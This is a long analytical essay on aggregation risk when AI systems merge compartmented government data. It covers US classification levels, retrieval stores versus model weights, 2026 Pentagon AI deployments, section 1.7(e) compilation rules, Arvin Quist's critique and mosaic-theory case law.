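# Aggregation risk when AI systems unify compartmented sensitive data

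## How secrets are kept apart, and how AI systems bring them together

Aggregation risk is the harm that becomes possible when someone holds or reads records together, beyond the harm each record could do alone. Governments have long assumed that a spy who collects enough harmless facts may be able to work out a secret, and they separate their files partly to prevent this. AI systems give them a reason to combine those files, because the systems tend to give better answers when they can draw on more records. Most of the public detail about how governments keep files separate comes from the United States.

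### Levels, clearances and compartments

Classified information is information a government has formally marked because its disclosure could damage national security. The United States marks information Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official called an original classification authority first assigns information to one of these levels, and anyone who later copies or summarises the material carries the mark forward.

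A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a given classification level. Clearance holders must also need a particular file for their work before they can see it, a rule known as need-to-know. Agencies put their most sensitive material in compartments, each with its own access list, so even people cleared to the right level can't see it unless they are on the list. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect their sources, and the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) does the same for some weapons and operations through special access programs. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), a former CIA analyst explains that an analyst who covers Iraq should not have access to covert reports on Chinese military technology, whatever their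 clearance.

The department separates its computer networks in the same way, with unclassified work on one, secret work on a second called SIPRNet and top-secret work on a third called JWICS. Companies do something similar, less formally. A law firm closes one client's case files to the lawyers who act for another, and a bank keeps its due diligence memos from its traders.

### What separation buys

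A hypothetical example shows the value of keeping files in separate stores. Suppose an agency divides 10,000 files equally among ten stores, each with its own hundred readers. Each year, each group of readers has a one per cent chance of including a thief who copies every file in its store. The agency loses an average of 100 files a year, but if the groups are independent, it will practically never lose all ten stores in the same year.

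If the agency merges the stores and admits all thousand readers, the chance that at least one group produces a thief is still 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent a year. But any thief now takes all 10,000 files, so the average loss rises to about 956 files a year. Losing every file, which was very unlikely when the stores were separate, can now be expected about once a decade.

The average loss rises because of greater reach, meaning the set of records that a given account, person or AI system can open. If the files were merged but only one of the original groups could open them, the average loss would stay at 100 files, though it would come from a rare loss of everything instead of many small losses. The calculation also makes separation look slightly safer than it is, because real stores are not independent. One intruder may be able to break into all ten stores if they run the same faulty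 software.

Separation can keep secrets from people who need them. A secret marked too high may never reach an ally, or may arrive after a slow review has made it useless. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memorandum of 5 October 2026 in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated classification procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Josh Wallin, a military AI researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told DefenseScoop that he agreed. He also thought that most of the information in question was not so sensitive that a wrong mark would matter much. That is a fair argument for sharing more, but a weaker one for merging files, since the sensitive ones would be merged with the rest.

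### The three places where an AI system holds data

Most AI systems now being introduced in government offices are built around a language model, a program that reads and produces text. Such a system can hold data in the model's weights, in a separate searchable store, and in the text the model is currently reading.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Training runs text through the model and adjusts these numbers until its predictions improve. The model can later reproduce some of the text, which researchers call memorisation. Weights last as long as anybody keeps a copy, and they have no access list, so every user queries the same numbers. An agency that trained one model on ten compartments could not block a particular analyst from nine of them. It could withhold the whole model, or train it to refuse certain questions, though the refusals might fail. German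 notes that a report of Pentagon discussions about training on secret data drew immediate criticism, presumably for this reason.

Retrieval connects a model to a searchable store of documents outside it. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to it, and gives them to the model with the question. The model uses these passages to write its answer, and its weights do not change. The store, like the weights, lasts as long as its owner wants. Unlike with the weights, an administrator can delete a single document from the store, or block one user from accessing it if the search checks permissions before passing anything to the model.

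A model's context is the text it is currently reading, including the question, the retrieved passages and the conversation so far. The context is lost when the session ends unless the system is set to log it. German reports that operators of secure government systems often have them erase questions and answers after each session, whereas a commercial service may keep an uploaded document in a temporary cache or use it in later training. Access lists don't apply inside the context, so the model can read all of any passage that reaches it, and the person asking can get at that passage through the model. Access therefore has to be controlled earlier, at the data store.

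The store is the only one of the three that both lasts and can be closed to a particular person, and a small industry sells systems that rely on this. In German's account, the model processes information while the secrets stay in walled-off libraries, and each analyst's assistant searches only the library for that analyst's task. A question outside that task gets no answer because the library has nothing to answer it with. The design is sound as far as it goes, though several of the people who vouch for it in the article also sell it. It keeps compartments separate only as well as the libraries' boundaries are drawn, and there is steady pressure to draw them wide. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, called this a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." A system given less information cannot do its job.

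AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools and accounts, add to the aggregation risk. An agent may run dozens of searches during one job without a person choosing any of them, and it can access whatever its accounts can access.

### AI on government networks in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude was the first language model on the Defense Department's classified networks, an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). German traces its arrival to a 2024 deal in which the data-analysis company Palantir supplied the secure software and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud. For a time, Claude was one of the few language models approved for those networks.

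Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar certain uses in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", and in February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk. By 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to the under secretary Emil Michael, who expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 under a different law that the removal could go on (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

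This dispute matters for aggregation because the model turned out to be replaceable. Michael said that all the work on Palantir's platform had moved months earlier, which suggests, but does not prove, that the classified records were in the platform's stores and not in Claude's weights. A model can be removed from the network in a few months, while the consolidated store, the single system through which users search records that agencies once held separately, remains for the next model to read.

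The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies with permission to deploy AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The May 2026 agreements cover two security tiers, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6, the lower tier, already holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

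The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, probably has the widest view of any platform. Commanders use it to follow the battlefield, direct forces and fuse intelligence from many sources, which deliberately brings together the kind of information that compartments keep apart. More than 100,000 people were using it in September, according to a Pentagon official. It is less clear who is responsible for it. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found on 24 November that the Pentagon's AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had removed all but its top two officials from its website, and that spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven program.

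Most military users use AI elsewhere, on GenAI.mil, a portal that the department opened in December 2025 for its troops, civilian staff and contractors. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The ChatGPT version is for controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which the government still restricts (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). User numbers have risen fast, but the reported figures differ. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week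 than Mazol had given for the portal's whole history. Perhaps only one of the counts includes contractors.

Accounts also differ on what the portal can reach. A senior official said earlier in the year that staff had used it to create 100,000 agents. In September another official complained anonymously to Vincent that they could not build agents on it or connect it to an inbox. For that official, at least, GenAI.mil still brought together only the text its user pasted into it.

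Mazol said that the department also plans to put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on SIPRNet, on JWICS and into special access programs, which are compartments in the strict sense. The aggregation risk depends on whether one model will serve several programs or each program will get its own sealed copy. Mazol did not say which is planned.

US policy favours connecting systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It also gives intelligence and defence chiefs 120 days, which ended on 3 October, to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is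 a part of a network with its own security boundary, so these exchanges would cross security boundaries. The order applies only as far as existing authorities allow, and it also requires a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI. The public text does not mention need-to-know or compartments, though the classified annex may.

Feinberg's October memorandum takes a similar approach to classification decisions. It starts a pilot, due within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided tools for deciding what is secret. Hundreds of officials now make those decisions with old software and many errors, and the department has a paper backlog of some 140 million pages. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the single reference for every original classification decision in the department. That would improve consistency,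 but it would also create a central guide to what the department considers secret, which an adversary might value more than many of the secrets themselves.

### What counts as aggregation risk

Aggregation differs from an ordinary leak of one secret. The harm from a clerk passing on a submarine's patrol route would be the same if no other file existed. A large breach is not always a case of aggregation. An intruder who copies a personnel database may do enormous damage, but the damage does not come from aggregation if those records had always been kept together for a purpose that required it.

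Aggregation risk arises when the outcome depends on joining records that used to be kept apart, which can happen in two ways. First, a single account can give a thief or a careless user records that separate stores would have refused them. Each file can do the same harm as before, but one person is more likely to get them all, as in the ten-store calculation. Second, the records can do more harm when read together. If h(A) is the damage an adversary could do with record A alone, and h(A, B) is the damage they could do with both A and B, then reading the records together adds risk whenever h(A, B) is greater than h(A) + h(B).

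A purchase ledger might show that a contractor with a code number bought an ordinary valve, while a staff list ties the same code number to a secret submarine. Neither record alone reveals anything about how the submarine works. Together they reveal which valve it uses, and an enemy engineer can then study that valve. Such a link between facts that are harmless apart is called an association. Inference is working out a protected fact from records one is allowed to read, so it requires no theft or rule-breaking. Wallin told DefenseScoop that faster declassification may speed up an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary pieces a secret together from documents released one at a time. Because of this risk, American law lets officials classify some compilations of unclassified items.

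Real incidents will mix these kinds of harm. Someone who stole a consolidated store would get single secrets that were always worth stealing, collections that were always kept together, and combinations that did not exist until an agency built the store. Only the combinations, and anything else the thief could not otherwise have reached, count as aggregation harm. Measuring that harm requires comparing what the thief got with what the same person could have got from the separate stores. The same comparison applies when nobody steals anything but an AI system reveals too much in answering a permitted question.

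## When law treats a collection as more sensitive than its parts

American officials may classify a collection of unclassified records if together the records reveal a secret that no single record reveals. This practice, called classification by compilation, is the nearest thing in secrecy law to a rule about aggregation risk. The rule appears in section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), among the limits on what officials may classify.

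The order is still the basis of the American system. The Congressional Research Service (2025) described it in December 2025 as current guidance for agencies, and no replacement seems to have appeared since. The sentence on compilations is older than the order. In 2008 the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, quoted the same words from the order then in force.

### The test in section 1.7(e)

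A collection can be classified if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

The purchase ledger and staff list from the submarine example would meet the first condition, because a shared code number links a particular valve to a particular boat. Without a shared code number, putting the two documents in one folder would have revealed nothing new, even if the folder looked sensitive.

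The link itself must then qualify for classification. An original classification authority must classify it, and the government must own, produce or control the information. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and the vulnerabilities of installations. The official must also expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified. A ledger showing that the same contractor sells chairs to the submarine's home port would reveal a new link, but that link would not qualify.

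The last condition requires officials to check what each record reveals by itself. If the staff list alone names both the valve and the boat, the official should classify the list. The condition must refer to individual items because no collection could meet it otherwise, since the items read together reveal everything the collection does.

Section 1.7(e) provides that such collections "may be classified". A collection can therefore meet every condition and remain unclassified because no official has acted.

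### How the Pentagon applies the test

The Department of Defense sets out the working rules in *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (DoD Manual 5200.45), which took effect on 17 January 2025. In a security classification guide, an original classification authority lists the classified facts about a program, with the level and duration of each. People who later write about the program follow the guide to mark their work. This is called derivative classification, and it does not require the authority to classify new information.

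Under paragraph 6.6 of the manual, the original classification authority makes decisions about compilations and must record them in the guide. The entry has to be clear enough for a derivative classifier to know what is classified, at what level and for how long. The official should also check whether another authority has already classified the same combination. The system therefore works best for combinations that somebody foresaw.

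The department tells its officials to avoid classifying data merely because a lot of it sits in one place. They may do so only if they can explain the damage that disclosure would cause. A compilation qualifies, in the manual's words, when "the whole is greater than the sum of the parts". In July 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Navy told classifiers in a dozen instructions to consider compilation because of the large volume of data on its networks and websites. The two positions are compatible if volume is only a reason to look for a revealing combination, but a hurried official could easily treat it as a reason to classify. The Federation thought classification by compilation was open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

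The manual also covers records that are already classified, so several Confidential items may become Secret when combined. This goes further than Section 1.7(e), which deals only with items that are individually unclassified, though an official could reach the same result by applying the ordinary classification standard to whatever the combination reveals.

The department's own guides pose the same problem. A guide made up entirely of unclassified lines can still show an adversary where a program's secrets lie. The manual lets officials protect an unclassified guide as controlled unclassified information because aggregation may expose critical information. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a 2026 legislative proposal that would strengthen this lighter restriction by letting the defense secretary withhold controlled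 unclassified information from public requests. If Congress agreed, the department could keep many collections from the public without showing that they met section 1.7(e).

### Associations, true compilations and bulk

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at an Energy Department site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tried to distinguish cases that officials tended to treat as the same. His *Classification of Associations of Information* covers associations like the one between the valve and the submarine. Suppose a scientist who has spent a career on one narrow technology visits a secret plant. The scientist's field and the plant's existence are both public, but the visitor log shows which technology is of interest there. Quist notes that during the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, experts often travelled under assumed names and people had to cover up slips of the tongue.

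Environmental records can create the same problem. Inspectors may ask for raw measurements of every chemical in the soil and groundwater around a weapons plant. Each chemical is ordinary, but finding one concentrated beside a particular building may show what workers do inside. Quist therefore wanted officials to check such data for patterns before releasing it. He also saw association as a reason to withhold facts that another country had already published, because if an American weapons programme published them too, readers would learn that it had a use for them.

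A true compilation, in Quist's sense, only arranges existing facts. One of his examples is a table of the road distances between all the cities in a state, which a clerk with no knowledge of roads could copy from public maps. The table saves time but contains nothing that isn't on the maps, so it would fail the first condition of section 1.7(e).

Bulk is a large amount of material, such as a shared drive with a million unrelated unclassified emails, and the Pentagon's warning applies to it. Totals are harder to categorise. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear weapons programme, gave its staff the example of shipping records. One record shows a trivial quantity of material, but enough records together show how much the programme is producing. The total is a new fact that depends on many records, so it arguably counts as a "relationship", though the order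 does not define the word.

The law focuses on new links, so it leaves out the other kind of aggregation risk, in which one thief can take more files, as in the ten-store example. An agency can limit that harm with access rules, but it can't classify a collection of unclassified files just because losing all of it would be worse than losing a tenth.

### Quist's case against classifying compilations

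Quist argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that officials should never classify a true compilation of unclassified items. He starts from a rule in Energy Department guides, often called the keystone principle, that nobody may divide a nuclear secret so finely that every piece becomes unclassified. He compares the secret to a photograph cut into a jigsaw puzzle. Officials must classify at least one key piece, or an adversary could collect them all and see the picture.

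By this argument, a compilation of unclassified pieces cannot reveal a secret if the compiler has added nothing. If it seems to reveal one, someone made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to classify one or more of the pieces. Quist's example is that the Defense Department sometimes classified a list of secret research projects' titles, though each title was unclassified, because the list showed research trends. He argued that if the trends are secret, officials should classify some of the titles, because otherwise an adversary can gather them one at a time and draw up the same list.

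Quist also made the argument with arithmetic. If disclosing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, disclosing an unclassified item does 0 by definition, because officials classify anything whose disclosure they would expect to cause damage. Disclosing a thousand unclassified items therefore does 1,000 × 0 = 0 units of damage, so there is no reason to classify the collection.

Guarding a list that an adversary can rebuild also wastes money, and staff who see it happen may take other markings less seriously. Quist had support inside the Pentagon, where a 1956 committee chaired by Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, cited the classification of such compilations as an "attempt to do the impossible".

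In a book chapter based on the report and also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist recalled a puzzle that E. Smith had posed in 1982. Suppose that the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. What is the status of a list of 23 locations, or of 499? Any cut-off looks arbitrary. Quist found the same flaw in real guidance. Some guides treated an inventory report on communications security equipment as unclassified but a "substantially complete" list of a site's equipment as classified, without defining the phrase. A classifier could take it to mean 75 per cent or 99 per cent.

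The vagueness also creates a legal problem, because applying such an entry requires users of the guide to exceed their powers. Only an original classification authority may draw the line between secret and not secret, and a derivative classifier who decides that 85 per cent is "substantially complete" has drawn it.

### Replies to Quist

Quist assigns unclassified items a value of zero, but some probably carry a little risk, because the order requires officials to leave information unclassified when they significantly doubt that it needs protection. If 100 such items each carried 0.01 units on his scale, they would add up to 1, the level of a Confidential item. His conclusion holds only if unclassified information is completely harmless, and in practice "unclassified" often means not harmful enough to classify.

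Quist came close to conceding this in a footnote about weighing the risks of release against its benefits. The risks of releasing many items may add up while the benefits overlap. If 100 project titles each carry 1 unit of risk and would each give the public the same benefit, worth 5 units, an official who considers them one at a time will approve them all. But releasing all 100 creates 100 units of risk for a total benefit of 5.

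Another reply is that the sensitivity of a combination is not the sum of the sensitivities of its items. The Defense Department held that a combination can supply an "added factor" that none of its items has. In the notation used earlier, h(A) and h(B) can both be zero while h(A, B) is large, as in the submarine example. Quist answered that such cases are associations, which he agreed officials could classify. He added that the official who released the pieces should have assumed that any reader may be an expert and foreseen the link. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to classify. Quist would classify the ledger or the staff list in advance, whereas section 1.7(e) lets an official leave both open and classify only the combination. The order's approach keeps more records usable, but it protects the secret only while nobody else can obtain both documents.

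Quist's premise that an adversary can always rebuild the collection is strongest for published facts and weakest for internal records, which outsiders may be unable to obtain. Many unclassified records sit on government networks, where an outsider would have to ask for them or break in. Quist argued that the government does not control such records in the way it controls secrets, since nobody locks them up. That was fair about paper left on a desk, but it is less fair about records held as controlled unclassified information.

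The silo puzzle is also easier to handle once an official has to name the link, as section 1.7(e) requires. If the secret is the total number of missiles, a list of 499 shows only that there are at least 499, unless the reader knows how close to complete the list is. The sensitive fact is then whether the list is complete, and an official can classify a statement that it is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, gave almost the same example in guidance that Quist quoted with approval. If the secret is a pattern in the spacing of the silos, 23 locations may be enough to reveal it, and a list should be classified once it includes enough locations to show the pattern.

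But if the worry is that each location gives an enemy one more target, the damage grows steadily with each one, and any cut-off is arbitrary. In that case, it works better for officials to follow the Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 advice and classify enough of the individual records that nobody can assemble a revealing number from the rest. The drawback is that an official has to choose which locations become secret while others of the same kind stay open.

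Quist was more willing to count when the items were already classified. He set the damage from a Confidential item at 1 unit, a Secret item at 100 and a Top Secret item at 10,000, and inferred that 100 different Confidential items should together be Secret. The items have to differ in substance, because disclosing 100 passwords to the same computer does little more damage than disclosing one. He liked the rule in theory, but it looked unworkable in practice. If one report had 60 Confidential items and another had 50 different ones, the two together would be Secret, so an employee cleared only for Confidential material could read either report but not both.

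The rule would be drastic if applied to a consolidated store. On Quist's scale, 10,000 different Secret files, each holding one secret, represent a million units of damage, or 100 times the threshold for Top Secret. Someone with only a Secret clearance could read any file in the store but could not have access to all of it. In a 1950 letter, the Atomic Energy Commission similarly told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to files whose Secret documents would, in combination, allow an accurate estimate of Top Secret information. Quist thought the instruction improper, but it was at least more precise than his own counting rule, since it depended on what a reader could work out from the files rather than on how many there were.

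### What the courts have decided

The main cases arose when the government refused requests for unclassified lists. All predate Obama's order by more than twenty years. This account follows Quist, who was arguing for a particular position.

In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), the plaintiff had requested the number and exact titles of all the memoranda issued since 20 January 1969 through which the White House commissioned studies and recorded decisions on national security. The Council drew up the list but refused to release it, then refused a narrower request for only the unclassified titles. Its staff secretary swore that the full set would show foreign analysts which issues gravely concerned the United States and how the president handled them. The federal district court accepted that the list was "reasonably classified in full, unclassified titles included".

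The judge did not rule out a later request for an existing list with the titles in scrambled order, which suggests that the sequence mattered most. Quist took this as support for his own rule. The compiler had added the dates and order, which let a reader match each study to world events. He also thought the result fitted the courts' habit of deferring to agency experts on what is secret. Deference probably explains much of the outcome, because the court relied on official affidavits about what a foreign analyst could learn.

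*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) depended even more on deference. A newspaper reporter requested four readiness ratings for each of the Army's 168 major combat units under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The district court ordered release, noting that 168 people could each request one unit's ratings, which would make the Army's compilation argument pointless. The Army replied that it would have spotted such a scheme "at a very early stage" and refused the individual ratings too.

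The appeals court in Washington reversed the order. Three generals had sworn that the Army always treated the ratings as classified, and the court gave great deference to the Army's interpretation of its own regulation, which was then about 18 years old. The court also accepted the Army's alternative argument that the full set of ratings was more sensitive than the individual ratings. The Army had strengthened its position by rewriting the regulation immediately after refusing the reporter's request, so that a single unit's ratings became Confidential.

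The case is therefore weaker authority for compilations than it first appears. If each rating was already secret, the full set was secret too, without any theory of aggregation. Quist was unconvinced by the added factor, because the generals described only the Army's combat potential, which a reader could work out from the individual ratings. That criticism would carry less weight under section 1.7(e), where the test is whether a single unit's rating reveals the state of the whole Army, and it plainly doesn't. Today's order also makes it harder to classify information after someone has requested it, because the agency must proceed document by document, under the direction of its head, deputy head or senior security official.

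Courts reached different results on the Pentagon's Technical Abstract Bulletins, which listed defence research reports. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a district court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry in the bulletins' indexes. The court did not rule on whether the department could classify the compilation, but the department then released the whole document because nothing was left to protect.

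A decade later, in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), a different district court upheld the classification of the bulletins without a trial. The federal appeals court accepted that officials could classify a compilation, which it described as classification in context. But it set the judgment aside because the lower court had not established certain facts, including whether many of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue available in public libraries. That question bears directly on Quist's premise that an adversary can rebuild the list, and the appeals court treated it as a matter for evidence.

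The Quaker organisation that brought the suit gained little from this. Before the case returned to the district court, the department replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of their information. The organisation argued that this showed officials could separate the sensitive parts of the old bulletins and should release the rest, but the court refused to order it. Deference helped the government most on whether a collection could reveal something harmful, and least on whether the contents were already public, because a judge could check that without relying on a military officer's judgment.

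### An AI system's index of unclassified files

Suppose a defence office loads 100,000 unclassified files into a retrieval store for its staff, and the software splits them into a million passages, each with its own list of numbers. To classify this index under section 1.7(e), somebody would have to show that it reveals a new and harmful link.

A simple index would probably fail the test. Loading files takes no expertise, so the index resembles Quist's table of road distances, and the Pentagon's warning against classifying sheer quantity applies. The numbers complicate matters slightly, because anyone who holds them can calculate how close any two passages are in meaning, and a million passages form about 500 billion pairs. But closeness in meaning is weak evidence of a secret link. Two passages about valves will be close whether or not they concern the same submarine, and the ledger and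 staff list might be far apart despite sharing a code number. The index makes the link easier to find, but it is hard to argue that it reveals the link before somebody reads the two passages together.

Officials could write rules in advance for combinations they know are dangerous. A classification guide might classify a program's purchase ledgers and staff lists as Secret when they are held together. A data store containing one would then need Secret protection as soon as a clerk added the other. Nobody could write such a rule for each of 500 billion pairs, so guides will cover only the combinations that officials can imagine.

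The store also changes constantly, so the silo puzzle can come up every day. A list of 22 silo locations may reveal nothing on Monday and a pattern on Tuesday, after a contractor uploads a survey of one more site. No author has finished this compilation or submitted it for review. An administrator who notices the change and, with no guide to follow, declares the index classified would be in the same position as Quist's derivative classifier deciding what "substantially complete" means.

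The Defense Department marks documents paragraph by paragraph, and Quist suspected that this was one reason it needed the compilation doctrine. Someone who marks one paragraph at a time can easily overlook what it reveals when read with the next. A retrieval system that splits files into passages and relies on each passage's mark would inherit those mistakes, and it could also place a passage beside others from documents its author never saw.

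### A summary that a model writes

The legal position changes when a model reads the passages and writes something new. An analyst might ask which suppliers matter most to the fleet. The model finds the ledger and the staff list, matches the code number they share, and replies that a certain firm makes the valves for the secret submarine. Each source was unclassified, but the answer explicitly links the firm to the submarine.

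Even Quist might accept that this answer deserves protection. He objected to classifying compilations to which the compiler adds nothing, but he distinguished them from works such as technical handbooks, where an expert selects and judges the material. He thought officials should classify those works when the added information was secret, or became secret through its connection with the rest. The model did more than compile, because it picked two documents out of 100,000 and drew a conclusion from them.

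Even if the answer meets every substantive requirement of section 1.7(e), nobody has decided to classify it when it appears on the screen, so it is unclassified unless a classification guide already covers the combination. The order reserves original classification for the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials who receive the power under the order. Each delegation must be in writing and identify the official by name or position. A model has no such delegation, and the analyst usually doesn't either.

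If a guide covers the combination, the analyst becomes a derivative classifier. The order requires derivative classifiers to identify themselves on the document, carry the right markings forward and list their sources when they draw on several classified ones. A retrieval system can help by recording the passages it used and suggesting a marking, but the order places these duties on "persons", who must train at least every two years and lose the power to apply markings if they don't. Responsibility becomes harder to assign when an agent writes summaries that only other agents read, because no person sees the combination when it becomes classified.

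The order has a provision for when no classification guide applies. An employee or contractor who originates information that they believe needs classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An analyst who asked for the summary can reasonably be treated as its originator, though the drafters in 2009 had human authors in mind. The provision depends on the analyst recognising the danger, and someone who asked a routine question about suppliers may not know that the valve matters. The agency's review is also slow. If a thousand analysts each requested ten summaries a day and reported one in a thousand, the agency would receive ten new cases daily and, at 30 days each, have about 300 undecided at any time.

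The order lets officials classify only information that the American government owns, produces or controls. A foreign analyst could give published American documents to a model abroad and obtain the same sentence about the submarine. That text would meet none of these conditions, so no official could classify it under the order. The government's remaining option is to choose which source documents it publishes, as Quist recommended.

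The Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment could shorten the delay inside the government by comparing new summaries with existing decisions. It is planned as the department's single reference for original classification decisions, but an authorised human must still make them. Wallin told DefenseScoop that AI could spread misclassification faster. The Pentagon did not immediately answer the outlet's question about which models the pilot would use. An official might approve hundreds of AI proposals in an afternoon and still technically comply with the order. The Pentagon's manual provides some check because it requires officials to be prepared to describe in writing the specific damage that justifies a decision if someone challenges it or a court case depends on it.

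That description would matter because courts tend to defer to officials. In *Taylor* the judges trusted three generals who swore to how the Army had always treated its ratings, and in *Halperin* they trusted officials who explained what a foreign analyst could learn. An official who had merely accepted a model's proposal could sign the same kind of affidavit. A judge would have less reason to defer to it, but would know that only if someone asked how the official had reached the decision.

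## What it costs an outsider to put scattered facts together

The executive order on classification can't stop a foreign analyst from deducing a secret from published documents. The analyst's only obstacle is the work of finding the documents and noticing that they fit together. For most of the twentieth century that work was slow and expensive, and officials and judges came to rely on that difficulty, often without saying so.

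### The mosaic theory in court

In law, the "mosaic theory" is the argument that an adversary can fit many harmless facts together into a secret. An early statement of it appears in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, had signed a secrecy agreement, and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld an order that he submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. The judges did not think courts were equipped to second-guess each classification. They wrote that a fact that looks trivial to the uninformed "may appear of great moment to one who has a ...".

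That reasoning favours the agency in almost any dispute, because the agency always has the broader view. The later dispute over Marchetti's book suggests how much improper classification that reasoning can hide. He wrote the book with John Marks, formerly of the State Department, and the CIA demanded 339 cuts but gave up about half of them in negotiation. A trial judge asked for proof that the remaining 168 passages were properly classified, and found it for fewer than thirty. In *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby* (1975) the Fourth Circuit held that the judge had demanded too much, and should have presumed that officials had done their jobs correctly.

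The mosaic image comes from *Halkin v. Helms*. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued intelligence officials and three cable companies, alleging unlawful surveillance. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The D.C. Circuit (1978) compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". It let the agencies refuse to say whether they had intercepted anyone's messages, because a foreign service could use a list of confirmed targets to work out which channels the Americans were watching.

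This is hard to fault as a description of intelligence work, but any particular claim is difficult to check. If K is everything an adversary already has, then releasing a new fact A adds harm h(K, A) − h(K), in the notation used earlier. A judge can read A, but K is in a foreign service's files, and the government's estimate of K is usually secret too. An agency can therefore claim that almost any A would add harm when combined with some K, and the person requesting the record can't show otherwise.

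As a law student, David Pozen wrote *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), which accepted that the mosaic theory was "essentially valid" but argued that agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways and that judges should scrutinize mosaic claims more closely. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he added that agencies turn to the theory when their cases are otherwise weak, and that challengers had beaten it in only one Freedom of Information Act case. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly distinguished the theory as an undisputed fact about the world from its more usual use as an argument for withholding information. According to Just Security, agencies have used the theory more often since the attacks of September 2001.

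Congress told judges to decide these disputes afresh, but the law professor Margaret Kwoka found that they routinely defer to the agency. Public Citizen's *Margaret Kwoka's new article on the Freedom of Information Act* summarises her work. Some deference is reasonable, since a judge doesn't know K. But a judge can ask the agency to name, in private, the other facts that would complete the picture. If the agency can't name one, it has only made the general point that facts can be combined.

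### Facts that are open but hard to gather

The mosaic theory concerns facts that the government still holds. A separate line of cases deals with facts that anyone may look up but few people would bother to collect.

Edmund Heine, a former car-company manager, spent part of 1940 and 1941 collecting information about the American aviation industry for a German company. He used magazines, newspapers, technical catalogues, trade contacts and exhibits at the New York World's Fair, and condensed what he found into reports. A jury convicted him of espionage, but in *United States v. Heine* (1945) Judge Learned Hand's appeals court overturned the conviction because Heine's sources had been open to anyone willing "to find, sift and collate" them. Hand also saw no workable limit to the prosecution's theory. In a passage that Quist quotes in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, another chapter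 of his book on classification, Hand listed steel output, crop yields and medical school curriculums among the facts that matter in a modern war. If summarizing such facts were espionage, an ordinary economic survey would be espionage too.

The government had a stronger law in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons plants. Nuclear weapons design, unlike Heine's material, is secret by statute no matter who produces it. Government lawyers also argued that public facts could become restricted once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, and a district judge stopped publication.

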